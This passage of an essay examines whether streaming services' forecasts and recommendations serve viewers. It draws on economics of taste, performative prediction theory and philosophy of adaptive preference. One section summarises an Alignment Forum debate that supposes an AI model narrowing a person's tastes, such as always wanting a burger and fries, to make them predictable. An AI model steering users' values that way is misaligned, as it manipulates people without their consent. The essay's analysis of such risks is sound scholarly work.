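Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, avoid this problem by denying that the tastes changed. They propose that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", and that economists should explain changes in behaviour by changes in incomes and prices, including some implicit prices.

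In their theory, people don't want a concert ticket or a recording for its own sake. They want something they produce for themselves with the recording, their time and their skill, which Stigler and Becker call music appreciation. At time $j$,

$$M_j = M(t_{mj},\, S_{mj}), \qquad S_{mj} = h(M_{j-1},\, M_{j-2},\, \ldots,\, E_j)$$

Here $M_j$ is the amount of appreciation, $t_{mj}$ the time spent listening, $S_{mj}$ the listener's musical skill and $E_j$ her education. Skill makes each hour of listening more productive, and past listening builds skill. Stigler and Becker treat this skill as a kind of capital. The cost of one more unit of appreciation, its "shadow price", is

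$$\pi_{mj} = \frac{w}{MP_{t_{mj}}} - A_j$$

where $w$ is the value of an hour of her time, $MP_{t_{mj}}$ is the appreciation that one more hour yields, and $A_j$ is the value of the practice to her later.

Suppose an hour of a woman's time is worth $20. As a beginner she gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of opera, so a unit costs her $20, ignoring the value of the practice. Ten years later she gets two units an hour, so a unit costs $10. She consumes more because appreciation has become cheaper, though her underlying desire for music hasn't changed.

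Her hours at the opera may rise or fall. If she wanted 10 units when each took an hour and wants 30 now that each takes half an hour, her hours rise from 10 to 15. If she wants only 15 units, her hours fall to seven and a half.

Stigler and Becker call this beneficial addiction. In harmful addiction, past consumption makes the person worse at producing what they want. A heroin user gets less euphoria from each dose over time, so euphoria becomes more expensive. If his demand for euphoria hardly responds to price, he will take more heroin while getting less euphoria. Stigler and Becker maintain that even this user, if he foresaw the consequences accurately, is better off than if somebody had stopped him.

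Longer hours on a streaming service could mean that viewers are getting better at enjoying costume drama, which would be a beneficial addiction, or that they need more of it for the same effect, which would be a harmful one. Stigler and Becker would tell the two apart by how strongly people respond to price, since a strong response suggests the beneficial kind. That test can't be applied to viewing hours on a flat-fee service, because there is no hourly price to vary.

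If their theory is right, it greatly helps the defender. Under it, the sister whom Netflix steered towards Korean drama in January has the same tastes in June. She now gets more from an hour of Korean drama because she has learned the actors and the conventions, and Netflix in effect trained her for free. The service did not override her earlier tastes, because they never changed.

Some evidence fits this view. CultureCase's *Theatre-going as a type of 'rational addiction'* (2016) summarises a study of 34 years of Italian data by Concetta Castiglione and Davide Infante, which found that higher theatre attendance tends to predict further increases, though ticket prices also matter. But either habit or a real change in taste could produce much the same pattern.

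An article in Mises Daily, which also favors free markets, complains that Stigler and Becker have "define[d] changes in taste out of existence". Most people who liked chocolate ice cream last year and vanilla this year would say that their tastes had changed, and nobody observes the constant tastes that supposedly lie underneath. Stigler and Becker concede that they can't prove their thesis directly, but defend it as more productive because an economist who assumes constant tastes has to keep looking for an explanation. That is a decent reason to use the assumption in research, but it doesn't show that steering viewers makes them better off.

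### Finding out what you like

Cultural economists have a second account, in which people have tastes but don't know them yet. Lévy-Garboua and Montmarquette, in *Demand*, a handbook chapter on the demand for the arts, compare it with a simplified version of Stigler and Becker's. Let $s_t$ be a person's taste for theatre in period $t$ and $x_t$ the number of visits. In the skill account,

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + r\,x_{t-1}, \qquad r > 0$$

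so every visit adds to the taste. In the other account, "learning by consuming", someone who goes to the theatre finds that

$$s_t = E_{t-1}(s_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

where $E_{t-1}(s_t)$ is how much she expected to like it and $\varepsilon_t$ is the surprise. The surprise can be good or bad, and beforehand she expects it to be zero. This version has room for somebody who tries opera five times and gives up.

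Their own evidence on theatregoers is modest. They estimated how strongly attendance responds to price. In their model, a response of one (a 10 per cent price rise cuts attendance by 10 per cent) means that past enjoyment has no effect on how much people go. The estimate was close to one overall and reached 1.47 among the most experienced theatregoers, so a taste discovered by going seems to matter mainly for people who already go a lot. This is also a weak test of the model, because they used the model itself to infer the price response from people's experience and tastes.

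Because people learn their tastes by consuming, a recommender can help them discover what they like. But they can only learn about things they try. Lévy-Garboua and Montmarquette describe an average person who starts with more taste for classical music than for popular music, but ends up preferring popular music because she hears it constantly and hardly ever hears classical. Her later choices are sincere, but they don't show what she would have liked best with a different upbringing.

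Experience may not correct the mistake either. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig show with a model that people can rank their options wrongly all their lives. They are least likely to discover their tastes for things they expect to dislike or seldom encounter.

McCain (1978) reached a related result by modelling the cultivation of taste, in which consuming a good changes how much a person likes it. If demand for what the good provides responds enough to price, more than one stable outcome is possible. People may then divide into fans and non-fans, and one nation may drink coffee and another tea for no deep reason. Everyone could be choosing what they now like best, though some might have been happier in the other group. In *Optimal Subsidies to the Arts in a Shortsighted World* (1981), McCain concluded that a market might need subsidies to stay at an efficient outcome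 when people cultivate their tastes. The argument uses ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, so even economists who take choices seriously can have grounds for changing what people get to try.

### Galbraith and Hayek

John Kenneth Galbraith made the best-known attack on consumer sovereignty in *The Affluent Society* (1958), before any of these models existed. He argued that rich countries overrate the importance of producing more private goods, because production there creates many of the wants it satisfies. Economists had justified production by those wants and taken them as given. Production creates wants passively, when people want what their neighbours have, and actively, through advertising. Galbraith called this the dependence effect.

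Galbraith accepted that even frivolous wants can be worth satisfying, but he questioned this when the effort to satisfy them also creates them. If demons gave a man a sudden passion for silk shirts every morning, there would be good reason to find him some shirts. But if he had raised the demons himself, and each shirt stirred them up further, he might do better with fewer demons. Galbraith also describes a humanitarian who keeps raising money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is running people over to keep the beds full.

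Hayek agreed that we learn most of our wants by seeing others enjoy things, and thought that probably only the desires for food, shelter and sex are innate. But he called it a complete non sequitur to conclude that the learned wants are unimportant. He argued that if Galbraith were right, literature would be worth very little, since nobody wanted novels before they existed. Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen was not "original with myself", and schools try to instil such tastes on purpose.

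I think this defeats Galbraith's premise that a want must originate with the person to be urgent, but it doesn't dispose of the doctor.

A reader who has acquired a taste for Austen is usually glad of it, and would be worse off without the taste and the novels. The doctor's patients need their beds, but they would have been better off if he hadn't injured them. The supplier created the want in both cases. What matters is whether people are better off having the want and satisfying it than having neither. We can't tell that from their choices, because an injured patient will choose the bed every time.

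Hayek also distinguished influencing a want from determining it. Every producer tries to persuade us, but each one's success depends on what the others do and on many other influences, above all the example of other consumers. The producers' "joint but uncoordinated efforts" are only one part of the environment in which tastes form. Hayek granted that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what people want, but he thought no producer could.

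Stigler and Becker answered Galbraith by arguing that advertising changes prices and leaves tastes alone. Say a viewer wants suspense, and a trailer convinces her that a series has twice as much of it per hour as she had thought. For her, the price of suspense in viewing time has halved, so she watches. But the theory works the same way whether or not her belief is correct. If the trailer was misleading, her choice shows what she expected, and she may have got much less.

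### One firm at every stage

Hayek pictured people looking over goods from many competing producers. Inside a streaming app, one company controls every stage from the forecast to the viewing figures, so the efforts to influence a viewer there are coordinated.

Even so, Netflix is far from determining what people want. When Zielnicki and colleagues simulated random recommendations, engagement fell by only 16 per cent. Netflix also cancelled six of the 23 American series it launched in 2025. If it could make people want its programmes, it would seldom need to cancel one. Word of mouth was the most influential source of recommendations in Mattias Frey's surveys, as Hayek would have expected.

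This evidence is about single titles and fairly short periods, though, and a service can have a lasting effect on tastes without determining them. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a consumer whose true tastes never change and who learns them from experience, while a provider decides what she experiences. She revises her beliefs only when something turns out better or worse than she expected. On average, that surprise is

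$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta u] = -\sum_i x_i\,(\hat\beta_i - \beta_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the amount of feature $i$ in what she consumes, $\beta_i$ is how much she really likes it and $\hat\beta_i$ is how much she thinks she does. Imagine a viewer who overrates suspense by two points and underrates comedy by two. A comedy thriller with equal parts of each will, on average, please her exactly as much as she expected, and she will go on being wrong about both.

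A provider would have to know her errors to do this deliberately, but one that knows nothing about them can still slow her learning. The most effective way is to keep offering the combinations she has already had most often. If it stops offering something altogether, she never finds out how much she likes it. Della Lena and colleagues mention Netflix as a modern counterpart to Microsoft, which bundled its own browser with Windows in the 1990s and so limited people's exposure to rival browsers.

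The model shows how Hayek's reply could fail even if he was right that no producer determines wants. But it has only one provider, and a defender of consumer sovereignty would say this makes it unrealistic.

**Rival services.** A Netflix subscriber can also watch Disney+, Prime Video or Apple TV+, and what she sees there may correct the idea of her tastes that she formed on Netflix. In *The Meaning of Competition*, Hayek described competition as a process that forms people's opinions about what is best and cheapest. He wanted to judge a market against what would exist if somebody prevented competition, and he thought a dominant firm did comparatively little harm if a more efficient one could displace it. Streaming does well by that standard. But rivals help a subscriber discover her tastes only if they offer something different, and each starts without her viewing history.

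Because subscribers can cancel, Netflix has reason to keep them satisfied, but only enough that they stay. A household might be willing to pay up to $25 a month for the present catalogue and $40 for one with more comedy. At a fee of $18, it would stay either way. Its payment shows that the service is worth at least $18 a month to it, but Netflix could neglect the household's favourite kind of programme without losing that money.

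People can read, see friends or go to bed instead of watching, and no streaming company arranges those options. This is probably the defender's best answer, because it applies even if every service offers the same things. These alternatives set a minimum standard, since people would stop watching a service that bored them. They don't show that the programmes people watch are the ones they would have liked most.

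### What the view has to assume

Consumer sovereignty assumes, first, that people could have chosen otherwise. This is usually true for two titles on the same screen, less clear for a title far down the catalogue that a subscriber has never heard of, and false for the courtroom comedy the service decided not to make. People may also stop wanting what they can't have, which philosophers call adaptive preference, and then they won't notice that it is missing.

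The view also assumes that people's choices are evidence of what benefits them, which requires that the viewer knows roughly what she will enjoy and that the trailer has not misled her. A defender can allow for mistakes and still say that her choices are better evidence than anyone else's opinion. That is convincing for deciding which programmes to offer her tonight. Even if Netflix gave her the taste for thrillers, her choice of a thriller is good evidence that she is better off having one to watch tonight. But to know whether she gained from acquiring the taste, we would have to compare her with the person she would have been if Netflix had shown her something else, and she never has the chance to choose between the two.

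## The view that a self-confirming forecast is no evidence of service

On this view, a match between a streaming service's forecast and what people watch is no evidence that the service has served anyone. If a service predicted that thrillers would take 40 per cent of viewing and they did, it could defend its commissioning by saying that it seems to know its subscribers well. But it made the thrillers because of that forecast, and people can only watch what exists. Galbraith complained that producers create the wants they satisfy. The view here does not depend on that claim, because a forecast can come true through the supply of programmes even if nobody's tastes change.

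### Can a published forecast come true?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy, because people would react to any forecast with enough authority and their reactions would make it wrong. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the reply to two papers from 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices and one by Herbert Simon on elections, where some voters flock to the predicted winner and others rally to the underdog. Both papers concluded that a public forecast can be correct despite these reactions.

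Let $\hat y$ be the forecast, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $R(\hat y)$ be the outcome that follows once people have heard it. The forecast is correct if

$$\hat y = R(\hat y)$$

At least one such forecast exists if $R$ is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The difference $R(\hat y) - \hat y$ is zero or positive when the forecast is 0, because the outcome can't be below 0, and zero or negative when the forecast is 1, because the outcome can't be above 1. Since the difference is also continuous, it must equal zero for some forecast from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct.

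Suppose a candidate would win 54 per cent of the vote after a forecast of 50 per cent, and 58 per cent after a forecast of 60 per cent, because some voters like to back a winner. If the candidate's share rises steadily between those two forecasts, a forecast of a little under 57 per cent will come true.

Without continuity there may be no correct forecast. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give a case in which the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half, and 0 otherwise. An app that predicts traffic jams would face this problem if every driver avoided a road as soon as the predicted risk reached 50 per cent. A forecast that was repeatedly updated to match the last outcome would alternate between 0 and 1 for ever.

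The theorem allows more than one correct forecast. If a service forecasts that 2 per cent of subscribers will watch a series, it may skip the trailers and bury the series in the catalogue, and 2 per cent watch. If it forecasts 30 per cent, it may put the same series at the top of the screen, and 30 per cent watch.

### Models that change their own data

Machine learning normally assumes that data come from a fixed source that ignores the model. Perdomo and colleagues dropped this assumption in their theory of performative prediction. They write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears once somebody uses a model with settings $\theta$. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's error, or loss, on one data point $z$, then its performative risk is

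$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

The settings appear twice in this formula because they determine both the predictions and the data that will test them. As a result, a model can be good in two different ways. A performatively stable model is the best available for the data its own use produces:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

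A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss once its effect on the data is counted:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining. They fit a model to recent data, use it, collect new data and fit it again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

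Here $\varepsilon$ is the most the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. $\gamma$ describes how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, so a high $\gamma$ means the data determine the best model precisely. $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point changes. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If any of the assumptions fails, retraining never settles in some cases.

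They also bounded the distance between the stable and the optimal model:

$$\lVert\theta_{PO}-\theta_{PS}\rVert \le \frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

where $L_z$ is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. When predictions have little effect on the world, the two models are therefore close together.

More recent work establishes stability under weaker conditions. *Online* algorithms update as data arrive, and the good ones do nearly as well over time as the best fixed model would have done on the same data. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), any algorithm with this property becomes performatively stable without the usual conditions. This is convenient for engineers, but it also means that a stable forecast is unremarkable.

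### A service with two genres

Imagine a service that makes only two genres, A and B. Each year it forecasts A's share of viewing, $s$, and commissions exactly that share of A. Viewing partly follows supply, so A's actual share is

$$a(s) = 0.55 + 0.8\,(s-0.5)$$

With equal supply, viewers would split 55 to 45. Every 10 points of extra supply adds 8 points of viewing.

The service starts with a forecast of 50 per cent, and A gets 55 per cent of the viewing. The next year the service forecasts 55, makes 55 per cent A, and A gets 59. The year after that, A gets 62.2. Each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 75 per cent, where the forecast settles. That forecast is exactly right, since the service makes 75 per cent A and A gets 75 per cent of the viewing. A's share was 5 points above an even split and is now 25 above, though no viewer's taste need have changed. The convergence condition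 holds because $\gamma$ and $\beta$ both equal 2 for squared error, so their ratio is 1, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.8.

Now suppose the company scores its forecaster on each viewing separately. A viewing counts as 1 if it is an A and 0 if it is a B, and the penalty is the squared difference from $s$. The expected loss is

$$a(s)(1-s)^2 + (1-a(s))\,s^2 = 0.15 + 0.5s - 0.6s^2$$

| Forecast and supply of A | Actual viewing of A | Expected loss |
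|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 0.15 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

The forecaster does best by making only A. The forecast is 5 points too high, since some people still watch old B titles, but it is wrong about only one viewing in twenty. A forecast of 75 per cent gets the total exactly right but is never very close on a single viewing. If the company scored only the annual total, that forecast would get full marks, and the forecaster would have no reason to go on to make only A.

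The bound on the distance between the two models rules out nothing here. Even with $L_z$ at 1, the smallest value that fits this case, the bound is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss also peaks when about 42 per cent of supply is A and falls on both sides, so a forecaster who started below that point and reduced the loss in small steps would end up making no A, although viewers prefer A. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the risk can curve this way even when retraining converges.

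Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk into two parts, which they call learning and steering. If $\phi$ is the current model and $\theta$ a possible replacement, then

$$PR(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D(\phi)}\ell(z;\theta)}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D(\theta)}\ell(z;\theta)-\mathbb{E}_{D(\phi)}\ell(z;\theta)}_{\text{steering}}$$

Say the service is at 75 per cent and considers a forecast of 100. On the current data, that forecast would have a loss of 0.25, which is worse than the present 0.1875. Once the service has switched to making only A, the loss falls to 0.05. The difference of 0.20 comes entirely from steering. A forecaster who only fits past data would stay at 75, and it takes one who counts the effects of the forecast to see any advantage in moving. (Whether recommenders in training acquire such an incentive is a separate question.)

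### Why accuracy can't show service

On a second, hypothetical service, viewers would split 75 to 25 between A and B whatever it made. Its forecast also settles at 75 per cent and is exactly right. Comparing forecasts with viewing figures would therefore not distinguish the two services. But on the first service, one in five viewings goes to A when it would have gone to B if supply had been equal.

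Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data a company collects there never give it a reason to doubt its model, even though a better model may exist.

A forecast can also turn out wrong because the system works. Schools across Wisconsin use an early warning system that predicts which pupils will drop out. If teachers help those pupils graduate, the predictions are wrong and the pupils are better off. Whether a forecast comes true is therefore a poor guide to whether it helped.

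In *Making a Murderer*, the philosophers Khosrowi and van Basshuysen make a related argument about tools that estimate a defendant's risk of committing crimes. They think that validating such a tool means finding out how it helps produce the outcomes it predicts. Ideally, its developers would separate the causes of crime that depend on the prediction from those that don't, and base a defendant's score only on the latter. For the two-genre service, the equivalent would be to find the 55–45 split and ignore the extra viewing that supply produced.

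"No evidence" is still too strong. If a series flops despite a large budget and the best place on the screen, the service has good reason to think that people don't want it. Success with the same advantages is weaker evidence that people do want a series, but it is some evidence, since they could have watched something else or nothing at all. The first service was also right that its viewers lean towards A.

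### What retraining can recover

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, turns that last point into a general theory, and it is the most serious challenge to the view. Hardt assumes that the average outcome for an item $X$ has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X] = \alpha f^*(X) + \beta h(X)$$

The first part is a "stable signal" that doesn't depend on the model. The second is the effect of the current prediction, $h(X)$. Here $\beta$ now stands for the strength of that feedback. In Hardt's example, $Y$ is the time a visitor spends watching a video, and the signal might be the video's quality. The prediction affects the actual watch time because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently.

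If $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1, retraining settles at $\alpha f^*/(1-\beta)$, a constant multiple of the signal. In the two-genre case, dividing the signal, a 5-point lean towards A, by 0.2 gives the 25-point lean at which the service settled. If $\beta$ is greater than 1, ordinary retraining makes the predictions grow without limit. Hardt shows that retraining can still settle on the right direction if engineers penalise large predictions or rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after every round. Rescaling works however strong the positive feedback is, though stronger feedback makes it slower. So if clicks depend 90 per cent on the display order and 10 per cent on quality, repeated retraining will eventually rank items by quality.

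This helps a recommender, which mainly has to put titles in the right order. A commissioner also has to decide how many of each kind to make, so the size of the difference matters. A comes first at either 55 or 75 per cent, but a fan of B would get a very different catalogue in each case.

Hardt also has a way to recover the size. When the two-genre service moved from 50 to 55 to 59 per cent, the first step was 5 points and the second was 4, and their ratio, 0.8, is the strength of the feedback. Removing the feedback from the figures leaves the original 5-point lean, so the company could have worked out the 55–45 split after two rounds of retraining. Once the forecast has settled at 75, there are no more steps to compare. The company would then have to disturb its catalogue, for example by making it 70 per cent A for a year and finding that A's share of viewing falls only to 71.

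The method works only if little else changes between one round and the next. If tastes drift, for example, the ratio mixes the drift with the feedback. The ranking is also reliable only if the feedback is about equally strong for every title. Suppose a drama would earn 10 million hours on its own appeal and a comedy 8 million, but the service promotes the comedy harder, so that its feedback is 0.8 and the drama's is 0.5. Retraining then settles on 20 million hours for the drama and 40 million for the comedy. This case is plausible because Netflix has obvious reasons to promote some titles more than others.

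Even without that problem, the split at equal supply is only what viewers would pick with their current tastes. It would not show where those tastes came from.

### The programmes nobody saw

Hardt also assumes that every kind of item keeps appearing in the data, even if some become rare. This assumption is reasonable for videos already on a platform, but it fails for commissioning. A rejected programme has no audience, so if the rejection was a mistake, the service never finds out.

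Suppose a service receives 100 pitches, makes 20 of them, and 16 succeed. Its hit rate is 80 per cent, whatever would have happened to the pitches it rejected. If all 80 of those would have failed, it judged 96 of the 100 correctly. If 60 of them would have succeeded, it judged only 36 correctly. A service that learns from its visible mistakes will also learn mostly from flops, which can only make it more cautious.

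Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. A familiar case is lending, where a bank sees whether people repay only if it gave them a loan. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that a single round of retraining on such data can take a model as far from the correct one as its settings allow, even if predictions don't affect anybody's behaviour.

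Their proof uses a small example that carries over to television. Nine in ten pitches are comedies and the rest are thrillers, and every one would succeed if made. The model has a single parameter. Increasing it raises the predicted success of thrillers and lowers that of comedies by the same amount. With complete data, the best value is zero, at which the service accepts every pitch. But if the parameter starts even slightly above zero, the service makes only thrillers. They all succeed, so retraining raises the parameter to its maximum. The service then rejects nine-tenths of the good pitches indefinitely, even though every programme it makes succeeds.

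A real forecasting model has many more dials and could rate both genres highly. It would still have no new evidence about comedies.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a cautious remedy. For each rejected case, the company uses similar accepted cases to estimate the range of plausible outcomes, then trains the model against the worst of that range. They tested this in a simulated lending market with 100,000 observations in each of 400 rounds. Among the methods that lacked the rejected cases' outcomes, theirs came closest to the model that complete data would have produced. Retraining on accepted applicants alone produced a model further from that one, and adding data from earlier rounds barely helped.

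The remedy depends on knowing how much outcomes can differ between similar cases. The researchers couldn't learn this from the accepted cases when the cut-off for acceptance was fixed, so they also tried estimating it from a small group of applicants accepted at random. A bank can afford a few small loans to people it would normally turn down, but a streaming service that commissioned dramas at random could lose tens of millions of dollars on each. It could commission cheap stand-up specials at random instead, but the results might not help much in predicting how fantasy series would do. Sometimes a rival makes a programme that the service rejected, but the service then learns only how the rival's version did with the rival's subscribers.

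The data can leave out people as well as programmes. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how well a company can learn about all the potential users of an app from its existing users when both groups react to its predictions. In the worst case, existing users "deceptively" fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. On the two-genre service, subscribers might watch more A while people who would have joined for B stay away. The paper finds a basic trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, so a service whose forecasts strongly influence viewing will have difficulty learning what people would watch otherwise.

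### Measuring how far a service can steer people

All of this matters more for a service that can move its audience a long way. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure for this:

$$P = \sup_{f\in F}\ \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}\big(z(u),\,z_f(u)\big)\big]$$

$U$ is a group of people and $F$ is the set of changes the firm could make to its algorithm. For each person $u$, $z(u)$ is their current data and $z_f(u)$ is what their data would be if the firm made change $f$. The formula averages the difference between the two over everyone in $U$ and takes the change with the largest average effect.

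Suppose all viewers of the two-genre service are alike, and let the data be each viewer's chance of watching A. The most drastic change the service could make from the stable point is to stop making A, which would cut that chance from 75 to 15 per cent, so its performative power is 0.6. If the service could move supply by only 5 points either way, its performative power would be 0.04. Anyone who quotes a figure for performative power therefore has to say which actions it covers.

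The formula can be applied to viewers, using the time they spend on a genre as the data, or to the people who make the programmes, using the length, type and other features of their work. The viewers' version would register both curation and changes in taste without distinguishing between them. The creators' version comes closer to the supply channel, since it measures how far a firm can change what gets made by changing what it predicts will do well.

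Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power can gain little from steering and may as well fit its model to existing data. In their simple market model, competition reduces this power, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes can have none. Streaming services are not perfect substitutes, because each has programmes the others lack.

Competition also does less about self-confirming forecasts than one might hope. When Hardt and colleagues let the number of identical firms grow, the market approached the performatively *stable* point of a monopoly. Colluding firms would choose the optimal point instead. If the same held for the two genres, competition would stop the services from making only A but leave them at 75 per cent, each with an accurate forecast and no reason to change.

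An outsider can estimate performative power without knowing how the algorithm works or what the firm wants. The formula takes the largest effect of any action, so the measured effect of a single action gives a lower bound. Hardt and colleagues suggest swapping the first and second items on a screen and counting how many people change their choice, provided that one person's screen doesn't affect another's choices. They take their figures from an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, a rise of 21 per cent over the second slot's average. In a later experiment described by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, researchers used a browser extension to rearrange people's search results. Consistently moving the top result down distorted its traffic by as much as 66 per cent.

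Netflix could easily run such a test, and it already varies its recommendations at random. The effect of commissioning would be much harder to measure, because the company would have to offer different catalogues to comparable groups, perhaps for years. Without that comparison, a test of the home screen gives only a minimum estimate of the company's influence.

A high score would not show that viewers are worse off, either. Hardt and colleagues treat power as a sign that a market deserves a closer look, and say that showing harm takes further argument. A service with a lot of power might use it to introduce people to programmes they come to love.

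### An objection from the Alignment Forum

Some researchers doubt that this is the right theory for changes in what people value. The dispute appears on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend, under a post called *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*. The post uses performative power to explain how recommenders could change people's values without giving them much say. According to the post, the change would likely make people more predictable, since firms profit from predictability. For example, an AI assistant might improve its results by narrowing someone's tastes until they always ask for a burger and fries.

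A commenter who has co-written research on how recommenders shift preferences disagreed. The commenter pointed out that most recommenders select the item a person is most likely to click on now, which can make people less predictable later, as clickbait may do. The commenter also argued that the concept of performative power focuses attention on firms that steer people for profit, although a well-meaning designer would face much the same problem, because nobody knows how to specify which changes in values are acceptable.

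The commenter's main objection was that performative prediction models only one step ahead, whereas values change over many interactions. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise reward over a sequence of decisions, already includes the person's later reactions. The commenter called it "strictly more expressive". The post's author largely agreed, but replied that the pressure towards predictability can come from the economy around a system even if the system predicts only one step ahead.

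The commenter is right about changes in taste. In the basic theory, $D(\theta)$ has no memory, so using the same model twice must produce the same data. A person who has watched six Korean dramas may react differently to the seventh, and a single $D(\theta)$ can't represent that. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a toy model. A viewer's attention span halves at each step and then grows by the quality of the last video, and watch time is attention span multiplied by the quality of the current video. A video of quality 1 gets 2 units of watch time after a long run of videos of quality 1, but only 1 unit after a long run of videos of quality 0.5.

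Perdomo and colleagues had already acknowledged that any problem in performative prediction can be rewritten as reinforcement learning. They chose the narrower theory because the broader one loses much of the structure that makes the problem tractable. Other researchers have since added memory to the theory, and the 2026 work on online algorithms also covers that case, so the gap has narrowed.

The objection has less force against the argument about evidence. The two-genre service's forecast becomes accurate without any change in taste, and describing the service in terms of reinforcement learning would not change the 55–45 split or the 75 per cent. Even with a longer horizon, a programme that nobody made has no audience. Dean and colleagues note that engineers often train reinforcement-learning recommenders on simulated users, and that most of the simulators treat the available content as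 fixed. A recommender trained that way could learn how its choices affect a viewer's next hundred evenings, but not how they affect what the service commissions next.

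## The view that it depends on how the taste was formed

Some philosophers think that whether an acquired taste deserves satisfaction depends on how the person came to have it. Hayek learned to love Jane Austen from other people, and a hypnotist could give somebody a craving for silk shirts. Both wants come from outside the person, but on this view only the Austen reader clearly gains when a supplier satisfies the want.

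Consider an invented viewer, Ruth, who used to like crime dramas. For five years her streaming service made little except reality shows, because its forecasts favoured them, and now she seems to love reality shows. Several histories could have led to this:

- When the new crime dramas stopped, she decided that they had always been slow and gloomy.
- She watched reality shows for lack of anything else, learned to follow the alliances and the editing, and began to enjoy them.
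- Her friends all watched them, so she set out to acquire the taste.
- She still prefers crime dramas and is making do.

### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. In *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1983) took the fable as a model of adaptive preference formation, his term for how people's wants shrink to fit what they can get. He used it against utilitarianism, here the theory that a society should choose whatever best satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't have them, and Elster argues in the chapter *Sour grapes* that this makes it hard to use the fox's preferences to justify his going without.

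Richard Holton's preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book separates two problems. The first is that if people adapt completely, they will be satisfied whatever we do, so we can't use their satisfaction to decide what to do. The second is that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he copes without them. Likewise, if Ruth would have come to love whatever her streaming service made, her love of reality shows is no reason for it to have made them instead of crime dramas. Her enjoyment shows only that she is better off with these shows than with an empty screen.

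Holton also points out that the fable is a slightly inaccurate picture of adaptive preference, because the fox has a false belief about the grapes and an adaptive preference needs no mistake. Ruth may remember well what crime dramas are like and no longer want them. A good trailer could correct a false belief about them, but it might not make her want them again.

Elster did not make this complaint about people who reshape their wants on purpose, which he called character planning. A Stoic or a Buddhist who tries to want only what is available has a reason for doing so, whereas a blind mechanism changes the fox's wants "behind his back". Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, collects other differences that Elster noticed. Adaptation tends to go further than the situation requires, and it usually makes people think less of what they can't have, while planners usually learn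 to value what they can have. So Ruth resembles the fox if she sneers at crime dramas, but she was planning if she worked at finding out what her friends saw in reality shows. These are only signs, though, and Colburn thinks Elster never clearly separated adaptation from planning.

Colburn proposes that a preference is troubling when it results from *covert* influence, meaning influence that can explain the preference only while it stays hidden from the person. Unconscious formation alone can't be enough, because hunger and tiredness also arrive without anybody deciding on them. He borrows an example from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice-cream advertising during a film and the audience leaves wanting ice cream. Someone who learns about the frames may still want it, but she must then find another reason or regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. Likewise, the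 fox can't sincerely go on calling the grapes sour while thinking "I call them sour only because I can't reach them".

By this test, Ruth's scorn for crime dramas is suspect if it depends on her not noticing that it began when the service stopped supplying them. Her enjoyment of reality shows is less suspect if she came to it by learning to follow them. She can know the whole history and still point to what she likes about them. The service may keep its forecasts and rejected pitches secret, but her taste doesn't depend on the secrecy. Much of what commissioning does to people's tastes therefore passes Colburn's test.

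### Nussbaum and Khader

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum looks at what people have adapted to as well as how. She describes women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who had no electricity, teachers or bus services and did not think this was bad, because they had never known anything else. But she doesn't object to all adaptation. A child who gives up the wish to fly like a bird, for example, avoids a lifetime of frustration. Nussbaum thinks we need an account of what people are entitled to in order to tell these cases apart, and she offers a list of central capabilities, which are things everyone should be able to do or be. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she defends using such a list and holds that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy.

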